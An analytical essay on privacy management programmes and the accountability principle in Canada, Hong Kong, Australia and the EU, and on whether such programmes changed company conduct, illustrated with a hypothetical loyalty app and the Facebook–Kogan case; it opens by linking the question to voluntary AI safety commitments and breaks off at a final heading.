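# Privacy accountability programmes of the 2010s: whether they changed company behaviour, and what that implies for voluntary AI safety commitments

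## What did privacy regulators ask companies to do?

A privacy management programme is a company's standing internal system for looking after personal data. It includes a person in charge, written policies, a list of the data the company holds, staff training, risk reviews, a plan for breaches and a way of checking that all of this still works. In the 2010s regulators in Canada, Hong Kong, Australia and elsewhere urged companies to build such programmes, often under laws that gave the regulators few ways to punish bad conduct. They hoped that a company which had to organise itself around privacy, and be ready to prove it, would make better decisions about data than one that waited for a complaint. Whether that happened also matters for AI, because the developers of the most capable models have since made similar voluntary safety commitments, in which the company writes down its own safeguards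 and outsiders often have little power to punish a lapse.

A privacy regulator is a public body that supervises how organisations handle personal data. It may be called a privacy commissioner or a data protection authority, depending on the country. The revised privacy guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, define it loosely as a body that is responsible for enforcing privacy law and has the power either to investigate or to bring proceedings (OECD, 2013). A consumer protection agency can qualify. The definition does not require the power to fine, although the guidelines urge governments to provide adequate sanctions.

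In practice, much of a regulator's job is inspection. Elizabeth Denham (2014) described how her office investigates a company in depth in *Converting Accountability into Credible Building Blocks for Consumers and Regulators*, a speech she gave as privacy commissioner of British Columbia. Staff read the company's documents, visit its sites, question front-line workers as well as project leaders, and look at how its computer systems fit together. They then tell the executives what they found and publish a report.

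### From one sentence to five elements

The programmes are based on the accountability principle, under which an organisation is responsible for protecting the personal data it holds and, in later versions, must be able to show that it does so. The principle first appeared in the OECD's *Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy and Transborder Flows of Personal Data* (1980). Under seven of the guidelines' eight principles, an organisation should limit the data it collects, keep it accurate, state its purpose, stick to that purpose, keep the data secure, be open about its practices, and let people see and correct their records. The eighth makes the "data controller", meaning whoever decides the contents and use of the data, accountable for complying with measures that put the other seven into effect.

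That sentence did not specify to whom the controller would answer, or what would happen to a controller who failed. The 1980 explanatory memorandum, which OECD (2023) quotes in later guidance, covered both accountability backed by legal sanctions and accountability based on a code of conduct, so from the beginning the word could mean a legally enforceable duty or only a promise. The memorandum was clearer that a controller who hires another firm to process data keeps the responsibility.

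Canada wrote the accountability principle into law in 2000, as the first of ten in its private-sector privacy statute, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act. But nobody had yet spelled out how an accountable company would work internally. The Galway project, an international group of experts from government, business and universities, began doing so in January 2009, hosted by Ireland's data protection commissioner. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a policy centre at the law firm Hunton & Williams, served as secretariat and published the result that October as *Data Protection Accountability* (2009). The participants included Microsoft, Google, Intel and the data broker Acxiom, along with regulators from several European countries, Canada and the United States. Privacy International was the only privacy campaign group listed.

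The group named five "essential elements":

1. The company commits itself to accountability and adopts internal policies that match an outside standard, such as a law or accepted industry practice. Its top management approves them.
2. It puts the policies into effect with tools and training, which are mandatory for the key people who collect and use personal data.
3. It monitors its own performance and periodically has an independent party verify it. Internal auditors can do this if they report to someone independent of the people they audit.
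4. It tells individuals what it does with their data, and lets them see it, correct it and, where appropriate, stop its use.
5. It offers a remedy to people whom its failures harm, and it answers to a legal authority with the power to enforce.

Under these elements, companies get discretion over how to reach privacy goals, and in return they must be ready to demonstrate that their methods work, even if no breach has occurred. The centre argued that the old arrangement, in which individuals read privacy notices and consented, asked too much of them. Consumer advocates worried that the new one would take away people's say over their own data, and the paper does cover uses of data for which consent is impractical. It also states that accountable companies must still obey existing law.

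The paper did not settle how a regulator would measure accountability. The experts described judging a whole company programme as "somewhat subjective" and left the criteria for later work.

### The Canadian guide

Three years later, in April 2012, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the commissioners of Alberta and British Columbia turned the elements into guidance companies could follow, *Getting Accountability Right with a Privacy Management Program*. Denham, who had attended Galway for the federal office, later explained that they wrote it because many businesses outside the financial sector "had no clue what accountability was". Others knew about the law but had a "paperwork of privacy" syndrome, with a few policies sitting unused. The commissioners wanted to fix the problem of empty paperwork, but nearly every part of their remedy also produces paperwork.

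Suppose a grocery chain with pharmacy counters in most of its shops wants to launch a loyalty app that customers scan at the till for discounts. The marketing department wants the app to record every purchase, track the phone's location all day so that it can send an offer when a customer walks past a shop, keep all the data indefinitely, and pass it to an outside analytics firm.

**Management commitment.** The commissioners wanted senior managers to appoint the privacy officer, endorse the programme's controls, pay for them, and report to the board. At the grocery chain, this would produce a board minute and a budget line. Senior managers' support should affect whether the company delays a launch when privacy work is running late, because without it the company will usually keep the launch date.

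**Privacy officer.** Every organisation must appoint someone to run the programme, such as an executive at a large corporation or the owner of a corner shop. Larger organisations need staff to support the officer. The company remains legally responsible. The commissioners wanted the officer's role to be "fundamental to business decision-making" and the officer to argue for privacy inside the company, not just hold the title. For the chain's app, this means someone entitled to object sees the design while marketing can still change it.

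Companies need reporting procedures so that managers know whether the programme works and staff know when to pass a problem upwards. The commissioners suggested internal audits, or customer and employee feedback in small firms, and noted that some organisations rehearse their response to a breach. A retail chain with a location-tracking app, for example, would write a reporting line and an escalation chart. If a customer complained that the app sent her an offer while she was visiting a clinic next door to the shop, help desk staff would use the chart to pass her complaint to someone who could switch the tracking off.

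**Data inventory.** The company records what personal data it holds, where, why, and how sensitive each kind is. The commissioners saw this as the starting point for every other part, and they wanted companies to ask whether they needed the data at all. For the app, the inventory would be a spreadsheet with a row for each item. The row for location might give "offers near shops" as the reason, and somebody could then notice that asking customers to pick their favourite shop would work nearly as well. Pharmacy purchases would be marked as sensitive.

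The guide lists five policies. They cover the collection, use and disclosure of personal information, including consent; access and correction; retention and disposal; security and responsible use of technology; and how people can challenge the company's compliance. Employees periodically sign off on them. The chain's retention policy should specify whether purchase histories are deleted after, say, two years or kept forever, and its security policy should specify which employees can open the pharmacy records. The company also has to tell the public in plain terms what its practices are and who will answer questions.

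Risk assessment is the part of a privacy programme most closely tied to a company's decisions about its projects. A privacy impact assessment is a written review, done before a project starts, of the risks it poses to people's privacy. EU law calls its compulsory version a data protection impact assessment. The reviewer works out what could go wrong for the people whose data the project uses, how likely and how serious that would be, and which safeguards would reduce the risk. OECD members used "risk" to cover a wide range of possible harms to individuals. The Canadian commissioners wanted risk assessments at least once a year, and also for every new project involving personal information and every new collection, use or disclosure of it. The privacy officer would take part in review and approval.

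The grocery chain would end up with a document identifying constant location tracking and the pharmacy data as the app's main dangers. Marketing might then drop the tracking or keep pharmacy purchases out of the app. Or the officer might record the risks, note that customers can switch location off in their phone settings, and approve the design unchanged. In both cases the chain would have completed an assessment. The company also assesses its own design. As the OECD pointed out in 2023, the company and the individual suffer different consequences when data leak, and where their interests diverge the company may have an incentive to underestimate the risk.

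The Canadian commissioners wrote that organisations "must" appoint an officer and "must" document their policies, but that risk assessments "should" be compulsory inside the company. They used the firmest language for the parts that are easiest to verify and furthest from any particular product.

**Training.** The commissioners asked companies to train new employees in privacy before they handled personal information, and periodically afterwards. They had evidence that this was needed. Human error, such as misdirecting a fax or sending a mass email that exposed every recipient's address, was the most common cause of the serious breaches that companies reported in Alberta. A retail chain would have a training module and a log of who completed it. The training would matter when, for example, a man asks what his wife has been buying and a shop assistant has to decide whether to tell him.

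The commissioners asked companies to name a person to manage breaches under a written procedure. At the time, Alberta's law required companies to notify the commissioner of any breach that posed a real risk of significant harm. Elsewhere, the commissioners encouraged companies to report breaches even when the law didn't require it. If someone steals the app's customer database, the procedure should settle in advance who tells the customers and how soon, rather than leaving executives to decide on the day. Executives have little reason to volunteer such news, which is how governments usually justify breach notification laws.

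**Contracts with service providers.** The chain stays responsible for data it sends to the analytics firm. Its contract should bind the firm to the chain's privacy policies, require it to report breaches and train its staff, and cover subcontractors and audits. The chain should tell customers if their data will leave Canada. Someone at the chain still has to decide how much data the firm needs and whether to use the right to audit it.

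**Review.** Each year the officer draws up a plan for checking the programme, with performance measures and a schedule. The company revises its inventory, policies, training and contracts. The commissioners called risk assessments "evergreen" documents, meaning that the company updates them when things change. Review would matter most if, a year after launch, an insurer offered to buy an analysis of pharmacy purchases. A working review process would treat the sale as a new use that needs a new assessment, rather than relying on the old approval.

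If a commissioner investigates a complaint or carries out an audit, the company has to produce all this and show evidence that it has put the programme into effect. In *CANADA—The new paradigm*, written shortly after the guide came out, John Jager saw this as the important step forward, because companies now had to demonstrate a programme that was effective and up to date. Jager was an executive at Nymity, a privacy software firm, and so had some commercial interest in the requirement. The penalty for falling short was modest. The commissioners warned that organisations would face "additional work" to establish or update a programme.

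### How the model spread

Hong Kong's regulator, the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data (PCPD), copied the Canadian guide almost directly. It published *A Best Practice Guide* in February 2014, with nearly the same headings, and acknowledged the Canadian text as its model. The legal footing was different, because Hong Kong's privacy law did not require a privacy management programme and a company that ignored the guide incurred no direct liability. The commissioner explained that the guide used "should" to advocate best practice.

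Hong Kong's version was weaker than Canada's in places. The Canadian commissioners treated the privacy officer's role as fundamental to business decisions and wanted the officer in an approval process for new projects. Their Hong Kong counterpart wanted the officer "involved where appropriate", with an "advisory or consultative role" in risk assessments. At the invented grocery chain, a Canadian officer might be able to hold up the app, while a Hong Kong officer might only be able to advise on it. According to PCPD (2014), the Hong Kong government, 25 insurers, nine telecommunications companies and five other organisations had pledged to run such programmes by 18 February 2014.

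Australia, by contrast, made this a legal duty. Since March 2014 its privacy law has required organisations to take reasonable steps to set up practices, procedures and systems that ensure compliance. The earlier private-sector principles had no such requirement, according to a note on the legal news site Mondaq. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) explained what it expected under the duty in its *Privacy management framework* (2015). The framework's four steps are to embed a culture of privacy, establish procedures, evaluate them and enhance them. Most of the content is similar to what Canadian regulators asked for, including impact assessments for projects that handle personal information in new ways. Companies should "consider" having their programme assessed by an outside party.

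The OECD adopted the same model when it revised its guidelines in 2013. Canada's privacy commissioner, Jennifer Stoddart, chaired the expert group. The revision kept the 1980 sentence on accountability and added a part on privacy management programmes. Under the new part, a company should fit its programme to its size and the sensitivity of its data, base it on risk assessment, and be prepared to demonstrate it to a regulator. By 2023 Singapore, Colombia, the United Kingdom and Japan had similar guidance, and the European Union had attached sanctions to the accountability principle in 2016. The OECD's 2023 guidance also covered data ethics, the idea that a company should ask whether a use of data is fair as well as lawful.

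### Evidence that a programme exists, and evidence that it works

Two grocery chains could both follow the Canadian guide and handle customers' data differently. At the first, the privacy officer receives the app's design a week before launch, writes and signs an assessment, and the app launches as marketing designed it. At the second, the officer sees an early draft, and the company drops location tracking and keeps pharmacy purchases out of the app. Both chains have an officer, five policies, a training log and a completed assessment, so a survey that counted those things would give them the same score.

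The survey would collect output evidence, which shows that a programme exists, such as officers in post, written policies and completed assessments. Outcome evidence shows that decisions or harms changed. For the app, it might be the designs from before and after the assessment, or a log showing that old purchase histories were deleted. Across an industry, it might be the share of projects that companies altered or abandoned after review, or a fall in harmful uses of data relative to similar companies without a programme.

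Counting privacy officers is not enough to tell whether companies changed how they used data. Companies that already handled data carefully may be the most willing to appoint an officer, so careful conduct could be more common at companies with officers even if the officers changed nothing. Where the law requires the appointment, as in Canada, a high count may mean only that companies obeyed that requirement. The officer could also be a junior employee with many other duties.

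Outcome figures can also mislead. Breach reports measure a kind of harm, but a company that trains its staff to notice and report breaches will probably record more of them, at least at first. A rising count could therefore mean worse security or more honest reporting. Complaint counts have a similar problem, since a company that tells customers how to complain will receive more complaints.

The people who built the model knew that measurement was a weak spot. A year after the Galway paper, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *Demonstrating and Measuring Accountability* (2010) returned to how companies show their accountability and how regulators measure it. The OECD's 2013 revision called on governments to encourage internationally comparable metrics for privacy policy. The Canadian commissioners asked each company to choose its own performance measures and to record both participation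 in training and its success, though participation is easier to record.

Output evidence, such as counts of data inventories and privacy officers, still has some value. A company with no inventory does not know what personal data it holds, and one with nobody in charge of privacy is unlikely to have reviewed its loyalty app before launch. A low count of privacy officers is therefore a fairly bad sign, but a high count mostly shows that companies heard what regulators were asking for.

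## Did these programmes replace enforceable rules?

On paper, these programmes did not replace enforceable rules. Canada, Hong Kong, the United States, Australia and the European Union all kept their existing limits on what companies may do with personal data while the programmes spread, and several added new ones. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), which ran the secretariat of the Galway project, wrote that accountability "sits on top of" other legal requirements and does not replace them (CIPL, 2019).

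But a rule can stay in force while the regulator stops applying it to companies that can point to a privacy officer and a set of policies. Whether that could happen in the 2010s depended on each jurisdiction's law.

| Place, about 2012 to 2018 | Was a programme compulsory? | Could the regulator issue orders? | Could the regulator fine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, federal | Partly: the law required a responsible person, policies and training, and the rest was guidance | No, though it could sign compliance agreements from 2015 | No |
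| Canada, Alberta and British Columbia | Partly, on similar terms | Yes | No, but a court could fine a company that disobeyed an order |
| Hong Kong | No | Yes, through enforcement notices | No, but a court could fine a company that ignored a notice |
| United States | Only for companies under a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order, and in a few sectors such as health care | Yes, mostly by settlement | Through the courts, mainly when a company broke an order |
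| Australia | Yes, in general terms, from March 2014 | Yes | Through the Federal Court, for serious or repeated breaches |
| EU before 25 May 2018 | Varied by country | Varied by country | Varied: the UK and Spain could, Ireland could not |
| EU from 25 May 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The claim that these programmes replaced enforceable rules is most plausible for the places in the table where the regulator had enforcement powers and the programme was optional. In the other places, either there were no enforceable rules to replace or the programme was itself a rule.

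### Federal Canada: no powers to give up

Canada's federal privacy commissioner had few enforcement powers for an accountability programme to replace. The Government of Canada's *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (2000) obliges an organisation to designate someone who answers for its compliance, but the commissioner could only recommend that a company obey, publish its name, or in some cases ask the Federal Court to step in. The court could review only one part of the accountability principle, a company's responsibility for the data it holds or passes to contractors, so nobody could take a company to court simply for failing to train its staff.

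The regulators who wrote the Canadian guide did not think it was enough. In May 2013, thirteen months after it came out, the commissioner asked Parliament for stronger powers. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *The Case for Reforming the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (2013), she had "no direct enforcement powers". In about 12 years her office had opened 38 investigations on its own initiative, carried out three audits and begun 17 court actions, under a law that may have covered over a million businesses. Some companies ignored its recommendations until a case reached court. Others consulted the office and claimed to take its concerns seriously, then ignored its advice. The commissioner wanted some combination of court-awarded damages, binding orders and fines, as well as a legal duty on companies to demonstrate their programmes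 on request.

A visible voluntary scheme could also replace rules more subtly, by making politicians feel less need to legislate, but the dates don't support this very well. The commissioner's office chose not to seek stronger powers in the 2006 review of the law because it was recovering from a period of instability and still learning to apply the Act. A 2010 reform bill died when an election was called. Both events happened before the guide existed. Two later bills, from 2020 and 2022, also died, according to the law firm Osler's *The Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (Bill C-36)* (2026). Bill C-36, the current attempt, would make a privacy management programme compulsory and allow penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher. It was still before Parliament in September 2026, according to Rijo's *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as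 Parliament returns* (2026). Voluntary programmes might have made the delay easier to tolerate, but Canadian reform was already stalling without them.

### British Columbia and Hong Kong: powers in reserve

The commissioners of Alberta and British Columbia signed the same guide as their federal colleague. Unlike the federal commissioner, they could issue binding orders, but they seldom did. An older article in Canadian Lawyer described provincial use of these powers as "judicious and restrained". Stephen Burns, a Calgary lawyer, said in the article that people might ignore the federal commissioner, who had little enforcement power, but tended to cooperate with the provincial ones because refusal could have direct consequences.

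A low count of orders is hard to interpret. The regulator may have become lenient, or companies may comply because they know it can issue an order. In *Speech at the 6th European Data Protection Days*, Denham (2016) gave three examples from her time as British Columbia's commissioner: a power company's smart meters, a car insurer's use of facial recognition and an employer's monitoring of staff computers. All three organisations followed her recommendations and paid for better privacy management. That is a much better record than the federal office reported, and her power to issue orders may be part of the reason. But all three were public bodies, which have less to gain from resisting a commissioner than a global internet company does.

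Hong Kong is the strongest candidate for a voluntary programme replacing enforcement. Its privacy law let the commissioner serve enforcement notices, and investigations fell after companies made their pledges. The fall could also have come from fewer complaints or better behaviour. Showing that the programme replaced enforcement would require evidence that the commissioner treated companies with programmes more leniently than others for the same conduct, or stopped pursuing some kinds of case.

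### The US, Australia and the EU: the programme as a rule

In the United States, these programmes were part of enforcement. The FTC, a consumer protection agency, wrote them into consent orders, which are binding settlements whose breach can bring fines. Each order applied to a single company, usually one the FTC had accused of wrongdoing.

Australia's privacy law put a programme duty on every organisation it covered, but it asked only for "reasonable steps" and didn't list them. In a submission on reforming the law, OAIC (2020) reported that some organisations had not fully documented what they had done. It asked Parliament to require organisations to appoint privacy officers and provide evidence on request. A 2017 code already held government agencies to stricter standards, including a written privacy impact assessment for every high-risk project and a public register of those assessments.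 Companies could be penalised for breaching their duty, but the regulator would first have had to argue about what "reasonable" meant.

The EU went furthest. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires companies to keep records of their data processing, assess high-risk projects and, in some cases, appoint a data protection officer. It is also the clearest example of substitution in the table. Under the previous law, companies had to notify their regulator of automated data processing, with some exemptions. The GDPR replaced that duty with internal procedures focused on high-risk processing, on the ground that notification had created administrative burdens without always improving protection. The new duty is also enforceable, but companies now keep documents that the regulator can request instead of filing forms with it.

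An enforceable programme may still not change what a company does. A regulator can more easily prove that an impact assessment is missing than that its conclusion was wrong. The grocery chain that signs an assessment and launches its location-tracking app unchanged would have met the duty to assess. A regulator would still need another rule, such as a limit on collecting more data than the app needs, to stop the chain.

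### Who made the case for accountability

Supporters of accountability programmes argue, roughly, that regulators have too few staff to police every company, that asking individuals for consent doesn't protect them, and that companies understand their own data better than any official could. They conclude that companies should build good programmes and regulators should reward those that do.

Two of its main advocates had different interests. CIPL is a think tank inside the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, which funded it in 2018 along with 61 member companies. CIPL notes that its papers do not necessarily represent any one member's views, but its members would benefit from smaller fines and more freedom to use data, and the firm advises companies on privacy law. Denham was a public official who enforced privacy law on behalf of British Columbia's residents. She had no obvious reason to want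 lenient treatment for companies, but she had helped write the Canadian guide, and a regulator with a small office benefits when companies do more of the checking themselves. She and CIPL had also worked together since Galway, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the view separately.

They did not agree on everything. Denham held that accountability could not work without a body that had the legal power to enforce it.

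### Regulators are short of staff

Privacy regulators do lack the resources to check every business. CIPL's *Regulating for Results* (2017) put the combined 2016 budgets of regulators in 26 EU countries at about €206 million, or roughly €8 for each business. The real figure per business was somewhat higher, because the budget total left out two countries and much of Germany, while the count of 26 million businesses covered the whole EU. Australia's regulator has also conceded that it cannot check compliance across the economy.

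A regulator without the resources to inspect how companies use data also lacks the resources to inspect their accountability programmes, and persuasion takes staff time too. After Canada's federal office published its findings on Facebook in 2009, following up on the company's promises took another year. An order with a deadline might have taken fewer resources.

Enforcement can also affect organisations beyond the one investigated. Denham said that after her office published a report on a data breach at one university in British Columbia, other major universities in the province made sustained investments in privacy. She offered this as a success for accountability, and it may be one, but an investigation and a public report prompted the spending.

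The shortage is partly a political choice, too. CIPL calculated that an annual fee of €20 from each business would raise €520 million, about two and a half times the budgets it had counted. When European regulators asked for money in 2015, they declared that rights nobody can enforce are "at best a delusion and at worst a deception on citizens", and they did not propose to enforce less.

### Consent does not protect people

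CIPL argued that constant requests for consent wear people out, and that individuals often can't judge what a company will do with their data. It said risk assessments, openness and remedies would protect them better. Few regulators would dispute these criticisms of consent. Australia's regulator, for example, agreed that the burden should not fall solely on individuals.

I think the weak step comes next.

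If consent fails, somebody else has to decide which uses of data are acceptable. That could be a legislature setting firm limits, but under accountability it is often the company that profits from the use. CIPL (2018) allowed an organisation to build its programme around a law, an outside standard or its own internal policies, and a company that chooses its own policies is judging itself against rules it wrote. Suppose the grocery chain's insurer wants to buy that analysis of pharmacy purchases. A law forbidding the sale would protect even a customer who never reads privacy notices, whereas under a programme she depends on how the chain weighs her interests against the insurer's money.

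Canada's federal privacy commissioner later accepted the premise but drew a stricter conclusion. Mondaq's *Federal commissioner tables recommendations for privacy law reform* reported that the office wanted the law to set an objective standard for accountability programmes if companies were to process more data without consent. Commissioner Daniel Therrien objected to the 2020 bill partly because it reduced consumers' control without making companies more accountable.

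### Companies know their own data

A company has inside knowledge of its systems, and general laws can't anticipate every product. CIPL inferred that companies that understand the risks of their particular uses can design better protections than a uniform rule would provide.

Companies sometimes don't know that they are sharing personal data. When the Canadian federal privacy office tested websites for leaks of personal information, the operators of one in four either did not realise they were passing data to third parties or did not clearly tell visitors about it. A data inventory would help those who did not realise, which is a point in favour of accountability programmes.

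Knowing about a problem also does little when a company has no pressing reason to fix it. In October 2004 a customer complained to the federal commissioner that a major retailer had resold returned devices without properly removing personal information. Another customer made the same complaint in February 2006. Both times the retailer agreed to the commissioner's recommendations. Journalists found the problem again in 2009, and the retailer effectively fixed it only at the end of an audit in 2011, nearly seven years after the first complaint.

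### A good programme should count in a company's favour

Supporters disagree about how much an accountability programme should count. Denham gave it modest weight. She would probably take full enforcement action if she investigated a complaint and found no privacy officer, policies or training, while a complete programme "could be a mitigating factor in my approach". In 2013 the federal office asked for tougher powers, but it also suggested that a working, up-to-date programme might reduce the damages a company owed. Both offers assume that the company could otherwise face a larger penalty.

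CIPL went further, asking regulators to consider a company's programme when choosing the type and size of a penalty and when deciding whether to investigate at all. It wanted companies to get credit for reasonable precautions even when an employee made a mistake. It also proposed treating a proven programme as a "licence to operate", one of the grounds for allowing broader uses of data, including in AI. If regulators granted all of this, a programme would bring fewer investigations and looser limits on data use, which is close to what critics mean by replacement.

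Companies with bad records can also show a full programme. The federal office kept receiving complaints about employees in financial services who appeared to ignore their companies' procedures for protecting customer data, even though the companies had privacy programmes and Denham had credited the sector with understanding accountability. The cases looked systemic only when taken together, because each one looked like a single person's error. The office gave no complaint rates, so banks may still have done better than other industries. But a regulator that excused each incident as human error because the company had a programme would never have seen the pattern.

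CIPL offers a partial answer, which is to reserve punishment mainly for conduct that is deliberate, seriously negligent, repeated or particularly serious. That works when the regulator is setting a fine, because by then it knows what the company did. It works much less well when the regulator is still deciding whether to investigate, because a polished programme could keep hidden the facts that would show the company didn't deserve leniency.

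The supporters do not think goodwill is enough either. *The role of DPAs in incentivizing accountability*, a version of CIPL's argument published by the IAPP, the privacy profession's main association, concedes that the threat of enforcement had been "a good motivator" for many companies. In *Getting the Best Outcomes*, a CIPL paper, the former UK information commissioner Thomas (2024) argues that fines alone do little to change behaviour and that orders to change a practice usually work better. He still wants regulators to have a meaningful "stick". He acknowledges that research on effective regulation has largely bypassed data protection, so much of the evidence about fines comes from other fields.

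How much leniency companies received is uncertain. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *CIPL Publishes White Paper on Organizational Accountability in Privacy Enforcement* (2021) reports that most of the privacy regulators CIPL surveyed in 2020 treated a demonstrated programme as a mitigating factor to some extent. CIPL wanted regulators to do this more consistently and openly. Until they do, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company with a programme got a smaller fine for a breach or avoided an investigation.

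## What did accountability achieve in Canada?

The Canadian privacy commissioner has dealt with Facebook since 2008, and most of the documents are public, so outsiders can see in some detail how the system treated one company. Throughout that time, Canadian law made Facebook responsible for the personal data it held. The federal commissioner could recommend changes but could not order them or fine the company.

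### What Facebook promised in 2009

In May 2008 the Canadian Internet Policy and Public Interest Clinic (CIPPIC), a legal clinic, filed a complaint against Facebook with 24 allegations on 12 subjects. Elizabeth Denham, then the federal assistant privacy commissioner, investigated. In *Report of Findings* (Denham, 2009), she cleared Facebook on four subjects and accepted its proposed fixes on another four. The remaining four were unresolved, and the most serious of them concerned third-party apps.

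Other firms and individuals ran apps on Facebook's platform, such as games, quizzes and horoscopes. There were more than 950,000 developers in some 180 countries (Government of Canada, 2009). When somebody added an app, its developer could by default receive almost all the information Facebook held on that person and their friends. Facebook did not tell the user what it was sharing.

Denham's office wanted Facebook to limit each app to the data it needed, to tell users which data an app wanted and why, and to get their express consent each time. It also wanted Facebook to stop giving apps any data about people who had not added the app. Facebook declined all of this in July 2009.

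A month later, Facebook (2009) announced a compromise, a "permissions model" under which apps would have to specify the categories of information they wanted and get the user's express consent before receiving any. The user would also have to approve access to friends' information. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2009) welcomed the plan, expecting it to make developers state what they wanted from a profile and why. In a letter to the commissioner, Facebook made further promises that it left out of its press release. Each app would link to a plain explanation of how its developer would use the data. Facebook would review the most-used apps every quarter, spot-check troublesome ones, and disable apps that broke its rules "when appropriate".

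Because of that letter, the commissioner's office stopped pressing for a ban on sharing friends' data. It could have checked compliance with a ban fairly easily, but the value of the procedure it accepted instead depended on how diligently Facebook carried it out.

In September 2010, in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner completes Facebook review*, Commissioner Jennifer Stoddart called the permissions model "a vast improvement" and concluded that Facebook had, overall, made the changes it promised. She also asked it to keep improving its oversight of developers. The model was a real improvement, given what apps could take before, but her office had confirmed only that an app received just the categories listed on the screen, that it received them after the user clicked "allow", and that the screen showed a link.

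### How a quiz collected data on 87 million people

In November 2013 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, launched a Facebook app called "thisisyourdigitallife". The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Facebook, Inc* (2019) traces how it worked:

1. Kogan offered people a personality quiz and paid many of them a small sum, through Amazon's Mechanical Turk (a marketplace for small online jobs) and the survey company Qualtrics.
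2. To take part, they logged in with Facebook, and a screen asked them to let the app have information about themselves and their friends.
3. Facebook then sent the app each quiz-taker's name, gender, birth date, city, "liked" pages and list of friends. From a smaller group it also sent posts and private messages.
4. Facebook sent much the same profile data about each friend, unless the friend had already changed the settings to prevent it. The friends received no notice that the app existed.
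5. Kogan combined the quiz answers with the Facebook data to produce personality scores, including scores for people who had never taken the quiz.
6. He passed profiles and some raw data on about 30 million Americans to SCL, the parent company of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. SCL added data from other sources and used the result to aim political messages at individuals.

About 300,000 people worldwide added the app, and through them Facebook may have disclosed data on as many as 87 million friends, roughly 290 per installation. In Canada, 272 people added it and about 622,000 friends were affected, many of them through people in other countries. Nobody in Prince Edward Island installed the app, for example, yet it could have collected data on 2,818 users there. Facebook maintained that Kogan had given SCL data only about Americans. The commissioners replied that nothing guaranteed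 this, and that Facebook had still disclosed the Canadians' data to Kogan.

The 2009 safeguards were in place throughout, and some worked as designed. Twice in 2014, Facebook's software detected that the app's link to its privacy policy was broken. Each time, Kogan supplied a working link within a day and Facebook cleared the warning. No one at Facebook read the policy, and by the time of the investigation the company could not produce a copy. It told the commissioners that reviewing the privacy policies of all its apps would be "too costly".

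Facebook had a better chance to catch the app in the spring of 2014. On 30 April it announced that most apps could no longer ask for friends' data, and that its staff would review any request for more than basic information, a process it called App Review. Existing apps had until May 2015 to adapt. A week after the announcement, Kogan applied to keep the app's access and add to it. Facebook refused the next day because the app was requesting more data than it needed to operate. But it let the app keep its existing access for another year, including access to some of the same kinds of data it had just refused.

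Facebook disabled the app in December 2015, after The Guardian reported that Cambridge Analytica was using the data in a US presidential primary campaign. It then asked those involved to delete the data and spent more than a year collecting written confirmations. It did not tell the affected users until 2018, when the story had become a worldwide scandal.

### What the 2019 investigation found

The federal commissioner, by then Daniel Therrien, and the commissioner for British Columbia jointly investigated Facebook. In April 2019 they found that it had broken the law on consent, safeguards and accountability. The accountability finding rested on a clause that requires organisations to implement policies and practices that give effect to the law's principles.

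Facebook's policies required developers to request only the data they needed, forbade them to sell it, and allowed them to use friends' data only within the app. Kogan's app broke these rules, as Facebook acknowledged. The commissioners described Facebook's privacy framework as "empty". They objected that Facebook had done little to check whether developers followed the rules, and had in effect left that job to the apps and to users.

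Much of their evidence concerned how Facebook monitored apps. It regularly reviewed the 500 most popular, which accounted for half of all app use. For the tens of millions of other apps, it relied mainly on automated checks, complaints and press reports. Kogan's app was too small to be among the 500, even though it reached 87 million people. Those people could not have complained about their friends using the quiz, because they did not know about it.

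Facebook also reported about 6 million enforcement actions against apps between 2012 and 2018, but that total is weak evidence of a vigorous programme. Some 2.8 million of the apps had been downloaded once or never, and Facebook could not tell the commissioners how many actions concerned privacy rather than other issues, such as misuse of its trademark.

App Review is better evidence in Facebook's favour. In its first four years it rejected outright about half of the 590,827 requests for extra data it handled, and the commissioners accepted that it reduced what apps could get. They also pointed out that it arrived five years after Denham raised the problem, and that it was a one-time check, so Facebook still knew little about what approved apps did with the data. It is unclear whether Canadian pressure had anything to do with the introduction of App Review.

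The commissioners believed that if Facebook had carried out its 2009 commitments in substance, it would have avoided the unauthorised access or greatly reduced the risk. That is plausible, but it probably slightly overstates what the commitments could have done. A proper review in May 2014 could have cut the app off a year earlier, but by then the app had been running for six months. A ban on sharing friends' data would have prevented nearly all of the disclosure, but the commissioner's office had not insisted on one in 2009.

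Facebook argued that it had done what the office had approved. The office replied that it had approved a general approach and tested whether the buttons worked, which did not entitle Facebook to leave the privacy policies unread. The office has the better case on the wording of the 2009 letter, because Facebook had promised monitoring as well as permission screens. Still, after Stoddart's 2010 statement, Facebook could reasonably have thought that the regulator was satisfied.

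### Facebook says no

The commissioners recommended that Facebook get meaningful consent for each app, show users which apps held their data, and notify people more widely about past disclosures. They also wanted Facebook to pay for a monitor, chosen by them, to report on its progress for five years, and to let them audit its privacy practices during that time.

Facebook disputed the findings. It offered roughly the consent practices it already had, would accept a monitor only on certain conditions, and rejected the audits as unnecessary, unreasonable and beyond the commissioners' legal powers. The last objection had some merit, since the commissioners had themselves noted that European regulators had broader powers.

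Therrien objected in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Facebook refuses to address serious privacy deficiencies despite public apologies* (2019) that organisations could reject his office's legal findings "as mere opinions". He announced that he would go to the Federal Court. Unlike Therrien, Michael McEvoy, the commissioner for British Columbia, could issue orders, but he reserved the right to act later and called for the power to levy meaningful fines. Three months later, the US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion.

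### Equifax, and Therrien's conclusion

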